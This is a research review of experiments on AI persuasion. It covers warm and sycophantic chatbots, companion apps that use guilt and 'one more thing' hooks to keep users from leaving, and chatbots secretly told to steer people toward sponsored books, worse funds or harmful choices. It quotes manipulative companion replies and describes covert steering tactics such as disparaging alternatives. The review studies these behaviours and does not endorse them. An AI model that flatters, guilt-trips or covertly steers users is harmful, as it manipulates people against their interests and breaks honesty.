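Even if a profile adds little, answering people's own reasons might still matter. Researchers usually test this by comparing a conversation with a message that can't respond. In the "levers" experiments, conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points in one study and 3.6 in another. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots increased the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate.

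Length could explain at least part of both results. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots in Chen's study wrote a median of 614 words, and the format and speaker also differed. A better test would show people the chatbot's side of someone else's conversation, so that they read as many words and claims as in an ordinary chat, but the replies address another person's objections. If they changed their minds just as much, answering their own objections would add nothing.

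The Polish experiment comes closest to this because its untailored chatbots delivered generic messages through conversation. Preventing the chatbots from adapting reduced the persuasive effect by an estimated 16%, while replacing the conversation with a short message in the "levers" experiments reduced it by roughly 30%. Conversation may persuade more than a short message partly because it contains more material, but the Polish estimate is too uncertain to establish this.

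Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, though they calculate that their studies could detect differences of 2 points or more. The studies should therefore have had a reasonable chance of detecting an advantage as large as the one in the "levers" experiments.

One of the two kinds of six-turn conversation used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments, and only asked about and responded to what people said. It was still about as persuasive as the versions that argued, which is hard to explain if chatbots persuade only by supplying facts. But all the approaches had small effects, between about 2.5 and 4 points, so GPT-4's arguments may have been unusually weak in these studies, rather than its listening unusually effective.

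## Experiments on warmth, flattery and emotional appeals

To test whether warmth persuades people, researchers need to change a chatbot's tone without changing its arguments. Yazan and colleagues did that in *Personalized to Persuade*, the experiment in which an AI assistant argued against a panel of experts.

### The same arguments in a warmer tone

Participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then asked the assistant questions, which it answered from a fixed set of counterarguments, and made both judgements again.

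The four assistants had the same counterarguments. One was warm, one was tailored to the participant, one was both and one was neither. The warm ones opened with praise ("Great question") and added emojis. The tailored ones referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. About 100 people talked to each assistant.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
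|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive because it lowered participants' confidence the most. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers estimated that, compared with the plain assistant, warmth alone reduced the effect by 7.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3) and tailoring alone by 7.6. Combining them reduced it by only 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

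The recovery is the least certain part of the pattern. The researchers had calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.24 standardised units, but the one they found was 0.20. When a study detects an effect smaller than it was designed to detect, the estimate tends to be too large. The evidence that warmth doesn't help much is firmer. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth changed persuasion by −1.9 points (interval −6.5 to +2.8).

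Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Praise may have made people suspect that the assistant wanted something from them, and emojis can make a writer seem less competent. Tailoring added about 21 words of analogy to each answer, which may have diluted the arguments. Dilution can't explain the recovery, because tailoring added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers. The researchers suggest that personal references sound natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a neutral one, but they did not ask participants how natural the answers seemed.

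Neither feature detectably changed what people decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. There was no comparison group that decided again without talking to an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. But the changes went so heavily in one direction that the assistant probably caused most of them. A yes-or-no vote can also miss small changes in opinion, since someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 66 to 62 has little reason to vote differently. The participants also had no personal stake in the decision, because they didn't have to live in Harborview.

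The experiment tested a limited form of warmth. The warm assistants used a stock compliment and a row of emojis, which didn't respond to anything the person had said, and participants rated them only 0.9 points warmer than the neutral ones on a seven-point scale. We can learn little from it about chatbots that show warmth by responding to the person, such as one that noticed Daniel was worried about his bill and slowed down to explain it.

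### Warmth and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues looked at whether people accept a chatbot's answers to factual questions. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. A warm version of the chatbot rewrote the neutral answers without changing the facts, adding "Amazing question!", emotional language, emojis and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

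When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral version of a wrong answer would have about a 67% chance of accepting the warm version, though the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 80%.

The researchers emphasise the wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant (P = 0.030). But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large, with odds 1.9 times as high, and just missed significance (P = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to accept the chatbot's answer, whether or not it was correct. The damage may also have been limited, because when the chatbot was wrong, the warm group did not give detectably fewer correct answers. Some of those who followed it might otherwise have picked a different wrong option.

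Most participants either looked something up on ordinary web pages for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look, though the researchers measured trust after the task, which may have influenced it. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether a friendly chatbot discourages it. The data are consistent with anything from a 90% reduction in the odds of consulting an ordinary web page to a tripling of those odds.

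The choice of questions and wrong answers may explain how people could agree more with wrong answers without checking less. The researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict, and for each wrong answer they used the most common misleading one in the search results. A participant who searched could easily find support for two answers and still have to choose between them, and the chatbot's tone might influence that choice.

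A friendly style seems to have lowered persuasion in one experiment and raised agreement in the other. In Harborview the assistant was contradicting experts, and compliments from someone arguing a case can look like a sales technique. In the quiz it had no visible opponent and nothing to promote. This difference could explain the opposite results, but both intervals come close to no effect, so one or both results could be due to chance.

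### Closeness and trust

People can also feel closer to a chatbot without trusting it much more. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, trust depended mainly on competence, but closeness depended more on warmth. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised closeness by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.4 for the same change in competence. Participants also found warmer chatbots less frustrating to use and a little more useful.

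Another 57 participants talked with chatbots that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone is feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Instructions to show more cognitive empathy raised trust by half a point, while instructions to show more affective empathy had no detectable effect on it. Both kinds made the chatbot seem more human and made people feel slightly closer to it.

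People may have placed more trust in the versions instructed to show cognitive empathy because those versions seemed more capable. In the researchers' checks, the instructions raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.3. This makes it doubtful that the result shows people trust a chatbot that understands them and don't care whether it feels for them.

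In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated their closeness to the chatbot at 2.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.7 for those who discussed biology or American history. Trust did not differ detectably between the two kinds of topic. Participants were about 21 years old on average and rated each version after only two exchanges, so these ratings are first impressions.

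### Flattery in a spoken debate

Unlike emojis and greetings, sycophancy often changes the substance of a reply, because a chatbot that avoids contradicting people has to drop or soften some of its points. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy in spoken conversations, where the user and the AI could interrupt each other. The researchers asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some participants then talked for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had either no assigned position or instructions to maintain one of these two positions. The researchers did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

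The AI assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view, compared with the control group. The AI assigned the opposite view moved people only 0.38 points towards it. GPT-4o with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Another language model then read the 452 transcripts and marked a conversation as sycophantic if the AI had reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it, either by agreeing or by greatly softening its disagreement. It marked 98% of the conversations with no assigned position as sycophantic, and about 87% of the others. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (−0.05 points, standard error 0.25). However, people in sycophantic conversations felt more in agreement with the AI, enjoyed the conversation more and found the AI more persuasive. The association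 with felt agreement was more than twice as large as the difference in felt agreement between people who talked to the AI with no assigned position and those who talked to the AI that said feminism had gone too far.

How persuasive people found the AI was a poor guide to whether their views had changed. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations and engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued the opposite, it engaged with the reasons of 83% of those who disagreed. Yet participants found it about equally persuasive in both cases. Frantzi and colleagues compare this to a poker face, because the AI kept validating people and maintaining rapport even when its arguments were weak.

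The lack of a measured link between sycophancy and opinion change does not rule out an effect. The researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, as they acknowledge, and an AI may flatter some kinds of people more than others. Sycophancy was also so common that only about 40 conversations were free of it. The interval around the estimate runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.4 points, and an effect at either end would be larger than the effect of talking to GPT-4o with no assigned position.

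The direction of the scale may also hide an effect of flattery. In their main analysis, Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions from "not far enough" to "too far". If they did the same here, flattery that helped the AI argue either side would raise the answers in one group and lower them in another, and the average effect could be near zero. A better test would measure how far each person moved towards the position the AI defended.

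Flattery could also influence people by hardening opinions they already hold. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied sycophantic advice about dealing with other people. Frantzi and colleagues cite this research as evidence that too much affirmation can entrench people's convictions and make them less willing to take responsibility. The researchers found no sign of such hardening in the feminism experiment, where it would have pushed people at opposite ends of the scale further apart in the sycophantic conversations.

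The topics may explain the difference. People have usually heard plenty about feminism already, so one more compliment on their opinion adds little. Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister may take the chatbot's agreement as a neutral verdict, even though her account is its only source on what happened. If so, agreement is most influential when the chatbot has the least information.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Yazan and colleagues, showed that training language models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In the steering experiments by Kirk's team, the most relationship-seeking setting also gave the most sycophantic answers. In the quiz, the researchers kept the facts identical, and people accepted more errors from the warm chatbot. A chatbot trained for warmth could therefore make more errors and have users who are more likely to believe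 them, though no experiment here measured both together.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the emotional appeals that companion apps make when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and more than half of the longest did. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

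For the audit, the researchers collected 200 replies to a farewell from each of six apps, 1,200 in all. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- *Premature exit* suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- *Fear of missing out* offers a reason to stay, such as a secret or a selfie.
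- *Emotional neglect* implies that leaving will hurt the companion.
- *Emotional pressure to respond* demands an answer.
- *Ignoring the user's intent to exit* carries on as if nobody had said goodbye.
- *Physical or coercive restraint* describes holding the user back.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise an overall figure of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including Flourish, 374 of the 1,200 replies were manipulative, or 31%.

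About a third of the manipulative replies used premature exit, the most common tactic and arguably the mildest. After four messages, a human acquaintance might well say "You're leaving already?" without being manipulative. Even without that tactic, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps used one of the remaining five tactics. Emotional neglect, the tactic closest to a declaration of attachment, appeared in 79 replies.

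De Freitas and colleagues argue that some apps exploit the moment of farewell, and they note that the apps profit when people stay longer. The audit can't establish that anyone designed the replies for this purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters that appeared on the screen, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users. A character may beg people to stay because its creator wrote it that way, for example as a jealous vampire. That explanation works less well for Replika, which offers a single supportive companion, and Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave. The replies reach many people, since Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

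### What makes people stay

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a farewell, and the software answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. The control reply wished them a calm and peaceful day. The others used five of the tactics from the audit, with wording from real apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for staying, but learned about it only afterwards.

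In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, set in a fictional app, and said whether they would consider giving up the app. The control reply in this experiment was a curter "Okay. That's all for now."

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Messages sent afterwards | Readers' intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
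| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the control reply did. The researchers' headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the multiple depends heavily on how engagement is measured. The averages for the most effective reply imply about 6 times as much time and 16 times as many messages as the control reply. These multiples are large mainly because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye. The most effective tactic held people for another 82 seconds.

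That tactic was also the least emotional of the five. It doesn't mention Jessie's feelings and only hints that she has something left to say. The reply that came closest to claiming affection kept people for the shortest time, though only about a second less than premature exit.

The comparison with the control group has a weakness, because a polite farewell closes the conversation while every manipulative reply leaves something to respond to. A control reply with an unemotional question, such as "Goodbye. Did you ever find that recipe?", might also have kept people talking. Without one, we can't tell how much of the extra time came from emotional pressure rather than an ordinary invitation to answer.

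Participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained the reply made them feel. Statistically, curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages people sent after all five types of reply. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for no detectable part of the effect. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so this is only suggestive, but people's messages are consistent with it. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each tactic. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. Everyone who received the "one more thing" reply showed curiosity, compared with 2% of those Jessie told that she needed them. In that last group, 21% pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", and 54% answered politely.

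The polite replies fit Nass and Moon's earlier finding that people are polite to computers. Some participants reassured Jessie or offered to come back in the evening while trying to leave. They were following a social rule, which takes time but doesn't require fondness for the companion.

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the "One more thing" hook worked equally well whether the conversation before the farewell lasted 5 or 15 minutes. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and did not detectably change how much people expected to enjoy continuing. Ten more minutes is a weak test of whether rapport matters, however. Guilt might well affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, and the researchers acknowledge that closer relationships could make appeals to guilt or obligation stronger.

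The goodbye was also somewhat artificial. The researchers decided when each participant would say it and offered three versions to choose from, so participants didn't need a real reason to leave. Users outside the experiment might ignore the hook more often, or they might be lonelier than a paid panel and find it harder to ignore.

### The backlash

The fictional app's plea not to leave raised readers' intention to quit from 46 to 70, and the reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm raised it to 74. Both replies also made readers more inclined to warn others about the app and more likely to think that someone should sue its maker, though the average for the lawsuit question stayed below 40 out of 100.

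"One more thing" did not detectably worsen any of these measures, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. This weakens the hope that the market will punish manipulation. A company that adjusted its companion to lengthen sessions would probably end up using small hooks like this one rather than having the companion say it needs the user, because the hooks hold people longest and annoy them least. The hook might stop working if the companion used it every night and never had anything interesting to say, but the experiment tested it only once per person.

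Recognising manipulation seems to help people resist it. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to continue the conversation out of curiosity.

Readers in the backlash experiment imagined using an app they had never opened. Someone attached to a companion might find the same plea touching, or might complain but stay. Real reactions did include some disgust. After the experiment with Jessie, a participant posted Jessie's reply on Reddit, and commenters compared it to possessive friends and former partners.

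### Why tone can change behaviour and leave opinions alone

To change Daniel's opinion of the fixed tariff, a chatbot normally has to make him think something new about tariffs, and "Great question" contains no information about them. Getting him to answer one more message is much easier because he doesn't have to agree with anything. He only has to feel that silence would be a little rude, or find the next line interesting.

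Accepting a factual answer falls somewhere in between. If Daniel can't judge the answer himself, he has to judge the source, and friendliness is one of the few things he can observe about it. The elaboration likelihood model predicts roughly this effect for a cue. This would explain why warmth helped the quiz chatbot, but not why it hurt the assistant in Harborview, where participants knew just as little about the subject.

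Feeling at ease with a chatbot can also raise people's trust in it without changing their opinions. In the feminism experiment, people credited the sycophantic AI with being persuasive, perhaps because they were rating how the conversation had felt.

Part of the contrast between the effects on staying and on opinions comes from how the outcomes are measured. Almost nobody keeps talking after a polite goodbye, so even a small effect is easy to detect. People have had years to form their opinions on feminism, and those opinions vary so much that a small effect of tone would be hard to detect. Experiments that find no effect on opinions therefore have not shown that the effect is zero.

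Keeping people in a conversation could still help persuade them by giving the chatbot more time to make claims. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI made about 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, so 82 extra seconds would leave room for three or four more. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion in the "levers" experiments, so a rough estimate of the extra time's effect is one point out of 100. This is probably an overestimate, since most people who stayed with Jessie spent some of the time explaining that they had to go. A single hook therefore adds little, and if warmth persuades people by keeping them talking, most of the effect would have to come from many return visits.

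### A claim of affection on its own

None of the experiments by the teams of Yazan, Kadambi, Frantzi and De Freitas isolates the effect of an AI claiming affection for the user. Yazan's warm assistants praised questions but did not say they cared about anyone. Kadambi's team varied broad instructions about warmth and empathy, and Frantzi's team did not experimentally vary sycophancy. Kirk's steering vector changes claims of affection along with many other traits.

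De Freitas and colleagues did not test a reply that claims affection without asking for anything, such as "I've enjoyed this, and I care about you. Goodbye!" The closest was Jessie's "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", which combines devotion with a reminder, a plea and a claim of dependence. People who disliked it may have been reacting to the neediness.

A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same friendly chatbot and the same arguments about the tariff, and randomly vary one added sentence. Some people would read "I care about you", some an equally long remark about the weather, and others "please don't go". The researchers would then measure opinions of the tariff, time spent, willingness to return and whether people looked up the regulator's forecast. If "I care about you" changed opinions no more than the remark about the weather, that would suggest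 the affection in companion apps doesn't persuade people in a first conversation, though it could still persuade those who have used an app long enough to believe it.

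## Experiments on purchases, donations and other choices

People's opinions and actions can change independently, so several recent experiments have measured what people do with their names, money or time after talking with an AI.

### Signing a petition

The largest of these are two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 14,779 British adults. The software assigned each person a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. A chatbot then tried to get them to sign it without revealing this aim. The control group instead talked with an AI about something non-political, such as recycling.

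Conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also received a bonus of 50p to £4, and those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot gave 8p more of it to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

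The chatbot had less effect on the one task that took sustained effort. People could click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click, and those in the persuasion group made only 2.3 more clicks on average. Without the petition on child poverty, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Why facts did less for signatures than for opinions

In the first experiment, prompting the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts. But it raised signing by 12 points, and the other prompts raised it by 13. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

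- *Issue information* gives facts and evidence about the cause.
- *Impact information* shows what one person's action can achieve.
- *Emotional activation* uses vivid images of suffering and injustice.
- *Implementation intentions* gets people to plan when, where and how they will act.
- *Identity labelling* describes them as someone who acts on their values.
- *Commitment escalation* leads them from shared values to a stated intention, and then to a pledge.
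- *Anticipated regret* has them imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- The *combined* strategy lets the model choose freely among the other seven.

The combined strategy raised signing most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Issue information came last at 16.2, although it had done best on opinions. Emotional activation, identity labelling, anticipated regret and impact information fell in between, averaging about 19 points. The result for emotional activation is weak evidence about whether a chatbot's warmth persuades people, because the strategy aims to make people feel for the pigs or the children, not for the chatbot. None of the eight strategies relied on friendliness towards the user.

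Facts may have done less to increase signatures because opinion change and signing depended on different people. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who already had. If Daniel already prefers the fixed tariff, he has little need for another price forecast, but asking whether he has his account number handy might get him to complete the form. Hackenburg's team compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. They also checked whether supporters' opinions were already too close to the top of the scale to rise, and found that this didn't explain the pattern.

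The researchers also report that effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. But the true correlation can't be estimated precisely from so few averages. With eight strategies, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation to predict. The weaker effect of issue information on signing is better evidence, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. It was weak only relative to the other strategies, though, since issue information still raised signing by 16 points.

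Claim density was the best-supported explanation for why people changed their opinions. If it matters less for actions, warmth might matter more. Two experiments on charitable giving offer some evidence on whether warmth does.

### Giving money to a charity

In the last of their four studies of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

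Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers raised it by 7p, a difference of 14.7p (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and those who donated gave about 13p more. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, so it outperformed the fundraisers by using facts, though not the kind that had been least effective on petitions.

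Participants also found the AI more empathetic than the fundraisers and enjoyed talking to it more, but this doesn't show that empathy raised the money. They rated the AI higher on everything the researchers asked about, including tactics it had no instructions to use. The largest difference, 15 points out of 100, was on whether their partner had helped them plan how to act. The researchers suggest that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything, and the empathy ratings could reflect this. The AI could also write far more than the fundraisers, who had to work without being seen or heard, and the study can't separate the effects of these advantages.

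About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on this new donation, and the gap between them was 1.4p (interval −2.2 to +5.0). A fading effect matters less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the money it has already received. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that one good conversation makes someone keep donating.

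In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) varied the tone directly. They had 360 people talk for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, making eight versions. Participants then divided an imaginary €10. Emotional chatbots did not raise detectably more than rational ones. Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was only borderline significant (P = 0.05). People also trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent.

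People who trusted the chatbot more also gave more, so the cheerful version would have seemed better from that correlation alone. The result for emotion is less certain because the manipulation didn't always work. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked with a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational. Pessimistic talk about dying animals may sound emotional even when it includes many statistics.

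### Choosing a sponsored book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick one of them about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading models, which did not differ detectably in persuasiveness.

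| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
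| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot told to persuade (61%) differed from ordinary search (22%) in both format and instructions, so the neutral chatbot is a better comparison. That comparison shows that nearly all of the increase came from telling the model to persuade, while the chat format alone added at most a few points.

The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero, because only 22% of those who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot and 15% of those whose chatbot hid its aim reported any bias. People who did become suspicious were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured, so the difficulty was noticing the bias at all. With the labels and warning, people chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points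 less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book highly, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the praise helped. Casting doubt on the other books was most strongly associated with shoppers choosing the sponsored one, followed by describing the others briefly and flatly. These are only correlations, since the models chose their tactics during the conversations, but they suggest why people noticed so little. The chatbots rarely made things up, and much of the steering was in what they said about the other books, so a shopper who checked every claim about the sponsored book might find nothing wrong.

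Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no detectable difference between conditions. The researchers infer that the chatbot created real conviction, because people it had steered valued their choice as much as anyone else did. Another reading is that few participants cared much about any of the books, since most people in every condition preferred the dollar even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. If so, it can't have been very hard to steer them from one book to another. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions and by 1 point among those who had used the search engine.

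### Steering people towards a worse option

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning from the harm of a bad outcome. A reader steered to a sponsored novel may suffer only the first harm, since the novel may be as good as any other. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice that had a wrong answer.

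Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods and then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the total at the end, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units a period, A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units per payment before growth, and B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. Growth multiplies both figures equally, so A is better for that person whatever the market does, but B is better for anyone investing 67 units or more a period.

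Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. That rose to 87% when a chatbot had instructions to promote the better fund, and fell to 34% when it had instructions to promote the worse one. Another group learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. The figures in that group were 90% and 35%, so knowing about the conflict of interest gave people no detectable protection. Human advisers, who were participants paid a commission, had less influence than the chatbot in both directions, with 80% choosing the better fund when advisers promoted it and 49% when they promoted the worse one.

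The chatbot strongly influenced people in a decision they found hard to check, even though it had no list of persuasive tactics and no instructions to be charming. The warm quiz chatbot also had its effect when people found it hard to check the answer. A friendlier version might have influenced people even more, but the experiment didn't include one.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to work through imaginary situations with help from assistants built on GPT-4o. Some people considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others considered personal troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant tried to help, a second secretly steered people towards a particular harmful option, and a third did the same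 using a list of manipulation tactics that included charm and guilt.

In the personal situations, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the helpful assistant and in about 42% with either manipulative one. For purchases, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for purchases with the helpful assistant, 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way.

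Giving a manipulative assistant a list of tactics did not detectably increase harmful choices compared with a manipulative assistant that had no list. The assistant with the list relied most on making people feel good, in 46% of its replies about personal troubles and 30% of those about purchases. It used guilt in 5% or fewer. If pleasantness alone had a strong effect, this assistant should have led to more harmful choices than the one without the list. The comparison doesn't isolate pleasantness, though, because the assistant without the list was also free to be charming, and both knew the participant's personality traits.

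Between 76% and 87% of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, but some participants raised the subject anyway. In the purchase situations, 13% did so with the simpler manipulative assistant and 29% with the one that had the list of tactics, so the extra tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the personal situations, the figures were 8% and 10%, perhaps because people expect a sales pitch when they shop but not when they ask how to make up with a friend.

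### Following advice about one's own life

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their own health, career or relationships, which may matter more to them than an imaginary problem would. A control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it.

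The control group talked with a chatbot told only to discuss hobbies. It still made suggestions, and 59.5% of the people in that group said they had followed its advice, 16 points below that figure. The two groups also received different kinds of advice, such as trying a new recipe and confronting a manager. The study had no group with the same problems and no advice, so it can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. Someone worried about sleep may already have been planning to go to bed earlier. The answers are also self-reports, and people may have said yes to seem cooperative.

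Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, another small benefit from tailoring like the one in the "levers" experiments. Overall sycophancy had no detectable link with following advice, but when the researchers analyzed its components separately, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and they warn that users shape their own conversations. Someone eager for approval might both draw more flattery and be readier to follow advice. Flattery may be hard to avoid in conversations about personal advice, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work in which models gave more sycophantic advice than people did.

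The advice did not make people better off than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and well-being in both groups was roughly back where it started. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives.

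The advice was mostly harmless, and the researchers screened every reply and blocked the dangerous ones (0.09% of the total). Their results therefore show how willing people are to follow ordinary advice, but can't tell us whether they would have recognised bad advice.

### Small stakes and paid attention

People had little to lose in most of these decisions. Signing a petition takes only a name and an email address, and the donors were giving away money they had just received. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost someone investing 50 units a period about 3p on average, and never more than about 13p. Participants therefore had little reason to check the chatbot's sums, and might have checked more carefully with their own savings.

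Luettgau and colleagues provide some evidence that people follow AI advice even when the stakes are higher. Another language model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of people said they had followed even the high-stakes advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems, even though the researchers had told them to treat the advice with caution. But the stakes were high only relative to a sample of mostly everyday problems, and nobody verified what people had done.

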